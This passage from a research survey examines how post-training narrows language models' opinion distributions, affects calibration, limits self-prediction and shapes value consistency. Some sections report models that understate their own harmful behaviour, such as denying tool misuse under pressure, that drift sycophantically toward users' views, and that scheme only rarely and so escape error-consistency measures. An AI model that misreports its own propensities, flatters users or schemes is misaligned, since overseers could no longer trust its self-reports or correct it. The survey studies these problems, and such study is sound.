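Those models are obsolete, but later work found similar concentration in newer ones. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, most of them records of human responses. In 20 of 21 comparisons, the tuned version's distribution was further from the target than the base version's. On a set of global opinion questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama.

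They also tested how well examples could steer the models. In many of these tasks, the model was given several of one person's answers and had to predict the next. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. But it helped more often than it hurt on eight tests of general ability, so the tuned models had not simply become worse at using examples.

The drops in accuracy were often small, and they understate the change. Gemma's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical probability it gave to a person's actual answer fell from 22% to under 2%. The tuned model's first guess was right almost as often, but it gave very little probability to the other answers people chose.

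Multiple-choice probabilities may not match what a model writes, so *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used free-form interviews and had a judge model sort the replies into the survey's categories. The study tested three matched pairs of models on 59 Pew questions about economics, for the US population and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. In the emulation task, the model answered as individual respondents and the researchers added up the answers. In the estimation task, the model stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the human distribution.

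| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made all three models much worse at emulation, even though the researchers sampled the post-trained versions at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. It made two of the three better at estimation. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, at 0.142. Post-trained models can evidently estimate how opinion divides and still not reproduce that division when they answer. They also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

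The base models led at emulation, but their error was about the same as the 0.271 that would result from giving every option the same probability. They did better than this uniform baseline on a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option, and the pattern of differences between their simulated groups resembled the human one, so they were doing more than spreading their answers evenly.

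*SimBench* (2025), by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, found a similar problem using 20 datasets of human responses, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. It compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by entropy. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match to the human responses and 0 is no better than giving every answer equal probability. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and disappeared at about 0.8 of the maximum possible entropy. Beyond that, tuning lowered the score.

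On the most divisive questions, equal probabilities are nearly correct, so a base model can score well by giving every answer a similar probability. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall. Hu and colleagues also took token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because stated percentages were more accurate for tuned models. Stating percentages is the estimation task, which post-trained models do best, so the comparison probably understates how much tuning reduces the diversity of the answers themselves.

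Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the mode-seeking KL in RLHF. Their statistical analysis supports a role for lower entropy, which lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.74 points, while the other effects of tuning raised them by 6.46. But comparing released models cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of the SFT that came before it, and *Value Drifts* gives reason to suspect that SFT caused much of the narrowing.

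### Do surveys measure values or question formats?

Critics object that a model's answers to a survey depend so much on the format that they reveal little about its values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) measured this dependence in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They asked 12 models ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on a two-dimensional map of cultural values, and varied the random seed and the wording of the instructions. For 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question, the standard deviations from these two sources added up to more than the standard deviation between models. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

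Nguyen and Ahmad summarise an earlier study of five frontier models that found cultural-alignment tests unreliable in several ways, including unstable answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also cites evidence that models' survey answers correlate only weakly with people's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) criticises most studies for scoring each question separately and ignoring correlations between answers. Suppose half a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A model that answered each question at random would match the population on each question, yet half its simulated people would answer yes to one and no to the other, which nobody in the population does.

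These criticisms apply most strongly to claims about a single model's exact position. Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio measures whether a survey can distinguish between models, and it would also be high if the models gave steady but similar answers. The broad result still held, since all ten models that answered enough questions to appear on the map were in its self-expressive half.

Comparisons of the same model before and after training are less exposed to format effects, because the format stays fixed. Dierking and colleagues also showed the two actions in both orders and averaged the results. Training can still distort the measurement. After SFT, three of their twelve Llama runs put almost no probability on either answer letter, so the measured preference was based on that tiny amount. But steerability was also below 1% in the six runs that kept at least 80% of their probability on the letters.

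The best answer to the objection comes from free-form tests. Studies by Dierking, Bhatia and Grief-Albert and their colleagues found that post-training shifted or narrowed stances even when models wrote their own answers. But steerability fell much less in Dierking and colleagues' free-form tests, which suggests that critics are right about the size of some effects, though not about whether they exist.

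### What a model's default should be

Whether a narrow default is a fault depends on what the model is for. Post-training is partly meant to make desirable behaviour reliable, and the model has to give some answer even when a user provides no context. A model that sampled its advice in proportion to public opinion could give two employees in the same situation opposite advice by chance. It would also reproduce views that few developers would defend. Santurkar and colleagues, who score models on how closely they match human opinion, warn against optimising this metric indiscriminately because a perfect match would include racist views.

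Others think a single default misrepresents legitimate disagreement. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether its customers are split 90–10 or 20–80. The example is weak because the chain could ask for an estimate, which post-trained models are fairly good at. The argument is stronger for advice. If raters favour reporting the colleague by 51 to 49 and everyone who asks is told to report, the advice omits the judgement of almost half the raters, and the person asking has no way of noticing.

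A steerable model can keep a stable default without imposing it. Dierking and colleagues compare this to an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Their DPO result at β = 2 shows that a model can have a strong default and still be highly steerable. But they consider steerability necessary but not sufficient, because users rarely state their principles and the model has to work out which ones apply. People who don't know that another view exists will not ask for it. Santurkar and colleagues add that a model which adopts each user's outlook could create echo chambers. Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching, a training method that controls how often each perspective appears by default.

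Steerability also has to be selective. In the till example, a developer might want view A by default, view B on request and blackmail never. Sorensen and colleagues ask whether companies can offer very steerable models while keeping their safety constraints. These experiments don't test this, because CDEval contains only acceptable choices. The quick recovery after recognition training is encouraging for offering view B on request, but it would be dangerous if harmful responses that training had suppressed came back as easily.

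## Calibration before and after post-training

Concentrating a model's probability on fewer answers also affects its calibration. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns or states match how often the corresponding claims are true. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability 0.8 given the model's information, meaning that "yes" is correct for 80% of the questions the model can't distinguish from this one.

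A predictor trained to imitate text answers "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest. A model that maximises a reward for correct answers says "yes" every time. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in the comments on *Mysteries of mode collapse* that text-davinci-002 was intended to answer "probably" every time, because the goal was to do what the user asked as well as possible. A user who asks once does not benefit from a one-in-five chance of getting "no".

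| | Responses | Share of the most common answer | How often that answer is right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | "Yes" 80%, "no" 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |
| Reward maximiser | "Yes" 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | None |
| Assistant | "Probably" 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | About 0.8 |

The assistant's output varies as little as the reward maximiser's, but the assistant expresses the uncertainty within its single response. It can do the same with values, since a balanced response to the till question covers views A and B even if the model gives it every time. A model whose responses vary little can therefore still be honest about uncertainty, but it is less useful to someone who wants twenty different story ideas.

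### Why likelihood rewards calibration

If the model gives "yes" probability q, its average log-likelihood on such questions is

0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)

If "yes" is the correct answer 80% of the time and a model assigns it probability q, the model's expected log score is 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q). The derivative, 0.8/q − 0.2/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.8, where the score peaks at −0.50. The score drops to −0.93 at q = 0.99 and falls without limit as q approaches 1. If the model instead answers "yes" with probability q and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, its average reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. This is 0.68 at q = 0.8 and reaches its maximum of 0.80 when the model always answers "yes". Even with a KL penalty to a calibrated reference model, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 answers "yes" 99.94% of the time.

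Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining should also calibrate a model's probabilities for whole texts. They consider multiplying the probability of every response above some threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the loss changes at a rate equal in size to the gap between the model's total probability on those responses and their actual share of the data. If there is a gap, a small change in s would lower the loss, and training should already have made that change in a flexible, well-trained model. They also show that a calibrated model can still make mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

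Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from strings to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Making every phrasing of that answer a little less likely would lower the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower the loss. But a model can learn the adjustment only if it can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word. They therefore expected calibration in base models that answer directly, but not necessarily after reward-based training or when a model reasons first.

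### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.95, of which 48 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.60, of which 26 are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

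Confidence scores can have a low ECE without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. The same model would have had an ECE of zero if it had assigned 0.74, its overall accuracy, to all 100 answers. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Others use the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

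A model's confidence can be measured as the probability of an answer token such as "B", the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, or a number that the model writes, such as "80%". Christiano's assistant would be poorly calibrated on the second measure and well calibrated on the third, so anyone who claims that post-training damages calibration has to specify which measure they mean.

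### Before and after post-training

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plotted the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D on an exam-style test against how often that letter was correct. The two generally matched before post-training but matched much less closely afterwards. The base and RLHF versions still did about equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so post-training had apparently distorted the probabilities without removing much of the model's knowledge.

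Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often it was correct. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated on mathematics and trivia when they answered directly. Post-trained versions were often overconfident.

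They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and an SFT version were better calibrated than a version trained with both SFT and DPO. This fits the theory, which covers SFT's loss but not DPO's training on preference labels, though the comparison involves only one model family. The result is also compatible with the large loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3 after SFT. On factual questions, a model that is right 95% of the time should give the same answer in about 95% of samples, so a loss of variety alone is not evidence of miscalibration.

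Reasoning before answering disrupted calibration even in base models. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples, so the models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because a model can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it.

Reinforcement learning on correctness tends to make models more overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during GRPO training on mathematics. The model's average confidence rose, and a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on a set of competition problems.

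### Rewards for truthful confidence

Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing is always the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3, so an answer given with confidence 0.8 earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9, so the same answer loses 1 point on average and "I don't know", which scores 0, is better.

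A proper scoring rule goes further and rewards the model for reporting the probability itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model writes an answer and a confidence c. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus the squared difference between c and that outcome. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

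p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)²

For any answer, the last term is smallest when c = p, so the truthful report earns the most. This leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. In the example, "yes" with confidence 0.8 earns 0.64, while "yes" with confidence 1 earns 0.60 and "no" with confidence 0.2 earns 0.04. The optimal model answers "yes" every time, as Christiano's assistant does, but also states its 80% confidence. It still maximises reward, and the reward has no term that favours varied answers.

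Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic scoring rule, though proper, can reward deliberate errors because its penalties have no upper limit. If the best available answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving it with 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by an absurd answer given with confidence 0.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs.

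| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only (RLVR) | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLVR appears to have improved calibration on HotpotQA, lowering ECE from the base model's 0.53 to 0.37, but a model that always claimed certainty and was right 63% of the time would also score 0.37. RLVR made calibration worse on the other datasets. The base model's ECE also shows how much different kinds of calibration can differ, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that the answer frequencies of Qwen2.5 base models were well calibrated when the models answered directly.

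RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while RLCR without that analysis still achieved 0.09. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large, and the confidences the model gave to contradictory answers sometimes added up to more than 1. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reported that existing calibration methods lowered accuracy more than Damani and colleagues found.

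*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) later identified another weakness. Even after training with scoring-rule rewards, stated confidences bunch on a few values shared by correct and incorrect answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this bunching persisted throughout reinforcement learning. On-policy sampling can explain why, since a model that almost never writes "35%" can rarely be rewarded for it. *On the Pitfalls* reduces the problem with a round of SFT before reinforcement learning, which teaches low confidence on wrong answers without teaching the wrong solutions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of from written numbers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains answer frequencies by rewarding agreement among samples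 when it tracks correctness.

### Stated confidence in recent models

Reasoning models generally state their confidence more accurately than earlier chatbots did. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation between stated confidence and accuracy of 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the other models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 15 models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, 0.103 each, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 they would have earned by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. GPT-5 did better at standard reasoning effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141), but high effort did not improve its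 score further (0.121).

Reasoning can also inflate confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving each problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472.

The same model's calibration can vary a good deal by task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, found that when GPT-5.6-sol reported confidence of 90 or above, its confidence averaged about 98% and its answers were right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same audit, at least when the evidence was easy to find.

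Models seem especially poor at forecasting their own success on very hard problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model choose open conjectures in geometry and estimate its chance of resolving each. Its estimates for 87 of them implied about 54 successes, but it resolved only 9. The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714.

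### Can models predict their own behaviour?

Questions of value usually have no correct answer to check a model's confidence against. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still treats uniform opinions as a form of miscalibration, measured against a reference distribution of valid responses. Someone has to choose that distribution, and people disagree about whether models should match public opinion. A model's own behaviour is a less contentious standard. If a model's stated rate of advising someone to report a colleague is 60%, anyone can check it by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers.

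Models can fail this kind of test even when the prompt supplies the probability. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models correctly gave 70% as the probability that a biased coin lands heads, but the probabilities they assigned to the words "heads" and "tails" did not match that bias. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models show the same gap between estimating and emulating human populations that Grief-Albert and colleagues found.

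Early results on self-prediction were encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 70B to predict properties of its own responses, such as the second character of its answer. The average gap between its predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Cross-prediction training, which uses one model's behaviour to train another, reduced the gap only to 21.3 points.

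In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017, while Llama 3.1 405B was right 80.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.216. Predictions were less accurate where behaviour varied. On requests that GPT-5.2 refused only sometimes, it predicted correctly just 66% to 69% of the time, and it made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level.

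These scores may reflect little self-knowledge, because any well-informed observer could predict that a chatbot will refuse to help build a bomb. To control for this, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict those rates. Predictions from a description of the situation had almost no correlation with behaviour (0.04). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better (0.35). Frontier models showed no detectable advantage, though the data could not rule out a small one.

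The errors also tended to favour the models. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On PropensityBench, which tests whether models misuse tools under pressure, they almost always denied that they would, and underestimated the true rate by 42 points on average. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before fine-tuning. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) suggests that self-prediction is hard to learn because a model's pretraining data cannot include its own behaviour and post-training gives it little incentive to predict that behaviour.

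None of these studies measured rare acts well. Gondil tried about three wordings of each request, so a model that complied once in a hundred attempts would usually seem never to comply. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where behaviour hardly varied, which removed several frontier models from the agent tests. Their findings on denial come from more common behaviour, but they are reason enough not to treat a model's "I would never do that" as evidence that the act has probability zero.

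Calibration rewards of the RLCR kind would do little to correct such denials. Under the Brier score, reporting c when the true rate is p adds (c − p)² to the expected penalty. If a model recommends blackmail once in a hundred responses and reports that it never does, this adds 0.0001. For an act with a rate of one in ten thousand, the same denial adds 0.00000001. The blackmail denial also adds only 0.01 to ECE. The logarithmic rule penalises these errors far more heavily. Reporting one in a million when the true rate is one in a hundred adds about 0.08, roughly 800 times the Brier penalty. A model could therefore have excellent calibration scores and still be wrong by a factor of thousands about its rarest behaviour, so developers need external estimates from sampling or extrapolation.

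## Whether a narrower model is a more predictable one

Models forecast their own behaviour poorly, so the people who rely on them need the behaviour itself to be regular. A model can be predictable in at least three senses. Repeatability means it gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again. Consistency across contexts means it takes the same stance when someone rewords the question, translates it or raises it in the middle of a long conversation. Forecastability means an observer who knew the model's stated principles could work out its stance in advance.

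Narrowing a model's responses to a prompt makes it more repeatable almost by definition, but doesn't necessarily make it more consistent or forecastable. Suppose someone asks two imaginary models the till question in four ways. The first four rows of the table show the share of responses that advise reporting the colleague. The remaining responses advise talking to the colleague first.

| | Narrow model | Varied model |
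|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 100% | 70% |
| "A friend at work" instead of "a colleague" | 0% | 70% |
| The same question in French | 100% | 70% |
| After ten messages about staff morale | 0% | 70% |
| Chance that two answers to the same version agree | 100% | 58% |
| Chance that two answers to different versions agree | 33% | 58% |

The narrow model is perfectly repeatable, but two people who ask in different ways get the same advice only a third of the time. The varied model does better on that measure, although it is much less repeatable. A tester who asked only the plain question would conclude that the narrow model always advises reporting. If the model's output also described this as its principle, an observer who believed it would mispredict the advice for half of the versions of the question.

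KL-regularised training permits this because the tilted target is calculated separately for each prompt. Suppose the reward model scores reporting 0.05 above talking under one wording and 0.05 below it under another, while the reference model gives reporting a probability of 0.60 and talking 0.39 under both. At β = 0.01, and leaving blackmail aside, this small difference in reward moves the target probability of reporting from 99.6% under the first wording to 1% under the second. In a real network the same parameters produce the answers to both wordings, which may keep the answers more similar, so only experiments can show how often such reversals happen.

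### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Repeatability is welcome only if the repeated answer is a good one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how far models' errors repeat. They wanted to know whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts:

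error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The main statistic, error-incoherence, is total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model repeats the same errors every time and 1 if all of the error comes from scatter.

Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and sampled it repeatedly, usually at least 30 times per question. On the knowledge tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Their main version of the decomposition uses KL divergences:

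average of −log f(correct answer) = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f)

Here y is the distribution that puts all its probability on the correct answer, f is the model's distribution over the options in one run, and f̄ is the geometric mean of those distributions across runs, rescaled to sum to one. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance.

A version based on squared differences gave similar results and is easier to calculate by hand. If a question has two options and the model picks the wrong one a fraction w of the time, bias² is 2w² and variance is 2w(1 − w), so error-incoherence is 1 − w.

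| Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The model in the top row has no variance and is wrong every time, so asking it again or taking a majority vote cannot help. Training the 60% model to always give its most common answer would turn it into the top-row model, removing all the variance but raising the total error from 1.2 to 2. The model in the bottom row is by far the best of the three and also the most "incoherent", because the statistic depends on the make-up of the errors, not their number.

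Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. They used multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs scored by which unit tests the code passed (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Open-ended versions of the safety questions had no correct answer, so they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function.

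The clearest result was that, on every task, errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that these experiments leave the conclusion underdetermined. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed the problem by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although about as accurate. Still, the researchers did not assign the lengths at random, and a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

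Even a very narrow model can be expected to accumulate some variance over many steps. If each of 100 steps goes the usual way with probability 0.99, all 100 do so only 37% of the time. Different routes can lead to the same result, but a model that varies little at each token can still vary a good deal in what it finally does.

The effect of size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy MMLU questions and stayed level or became less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. In a survey, one group ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence, and those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The survey is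 better evidence of how people use these words than of how language models behave.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked much better. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias did not change. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

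Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems will probably fail on complex tasks in inconsistent ways, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal. They acknowledge that their experiments do not identify why incoherence grows with length, and that bias can be defined only where there is a correct answer, which rules out most questions of value. They also believe their tasks had well-specified objectives. If developers train towards the wrong objective, they expect that mistake to account for most of the error as models become more capable, because the other errors shrink. A reward model that scores blackmail above honest advice would be an example of a wrong objective.

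*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, disputed how far these findings apply to superintelligent systems. In the comments, members of the research team agreed that they had overstated some implications, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they had measured. They had not studied whether the errors within a single run fit together. They rejected the charge that they had assumed away deceptive schemers, arguing that a schemer would consistently reach an outcome its developers did not want, which would show up as bias. That is right for a model that schemes in most runs, but if a model schemed in one run in a hundred, the formula above would count 99% of the resulting error as variance, even if the model acted purposefully in that run.

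### Values across wordings, languages and conversations

Models can be inconsistent even on easy questions unrelated to values. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But they passed only 85.8% of question sets on average when they had to answer four close variants correctly four times each.

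Some models are consistent about values, as well as giving the same answer when a question is repeated. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and put them to 25 physicians and 12 models. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model, asked ten times, gave the same recommendation at least nine times on 82% of the dilemmas. When the researchers paraphrased the value-laden sentences, three frontier models changed their recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. When the values in those sentences were reversed, the models changed their recommendation 23% of the time.

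Chandak and colleagues read this as evidence that the models respond to values more than to wording. But 77% of the recommendations also stayed the same after the reversal. High consistency could mean that the other facts of a case often justify the same choice, or that the models gave the patient's values too little weight.

Other changes of context have larger effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 37.9% of them, the models' verdict survived small edits to the text but flipped when the researchers changed the story's point of view. A consistency test that only swapped words would have missed all of these reversals. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and in long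 ones.

Some models' answers depend heavily on the language of the question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda in German, French, Italian and Romansh and asked them to vote. He set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, so repeating a prompt should have produced nearly the same answer. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98% of the referenda and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on only 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Llama and Mistral come close to the narrow model in the table above. Comparisons between models held up better in *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in eleven models. Changing the language moved the scores by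 more than sampling noise but left the ranking of the models largely intact.

Conversations add pressure from the user. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the model gave the same verdict in the fifth turn as in the first in only 31.5% of conversations, and in 44% it moved from disagreement or neutrality to sharing the user's assigned position. Those users were trying to persuade the model, but *Model vs. User* (2026) found drift even when nobody had steered the model towards a value. Models expressed values strongly in the first turn and more mildly later. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined the main direction along which the internal activations of three open models differ between roles. Long conversations about philosophy and therapy most often moved the models away from their usual assistant role, while conversations about coding generally did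 not.

Some of this movement is desirable, because a good argument ought to change a model's verdict. A model that could no longer be steered would look more consistent for that reason alone. Rewording a prompt can also change the probability of a harmful response, which is separate from the stance the model usually takes.

Few of these studies compare a model before and after training. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma 4 model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, with the model judging which of its own arguments were better. They then tested it on ambiguous moral choices from another dataset. Reversing the order of the two options changed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time and the trained model's verdict 6.6% of the time. Hedged or indirect advice also fell, from 25.5% of responses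 to 6.2%.

Training made the model's verdicts more consistent but did not improve them. The model accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It still sided with whichever party was telling the story in about 44% of cases. The gain in consistency did not extend to judging pairs of other people's arguments, where swapping the order changed the trained model's preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from about 30% before training.

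### Forecasting a stance from stated principles

Barmettler also tested whether a political questionnaire could predict the models' referendum votes. On 67 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, the models generally agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referenda, the eight models that gave usable answers mostly agreed with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The questionnaire offered four possible answers and the referenda two, which explains part of the drop in agreement but probably not the change in which parties the models agreed with.

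Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the referenda and Mistral on 83%, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. The simple rule of always predicting a no vote would have forecast both models well, but no list of political principles would have revealed this tendency to reject change.

Another weakness of written principles is that they often conflict. Developers set out the behaviour they want in documents called model specifications or constitutions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate principles and found over 70,000 in which models' behaviour diverged significantly. Strong divergence was a good predictor of contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that even models trained on the same specification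 disagreed. It explains that annotators and training algorithms have a lot of discretion in settling cases where principles conflict or leave a gap.

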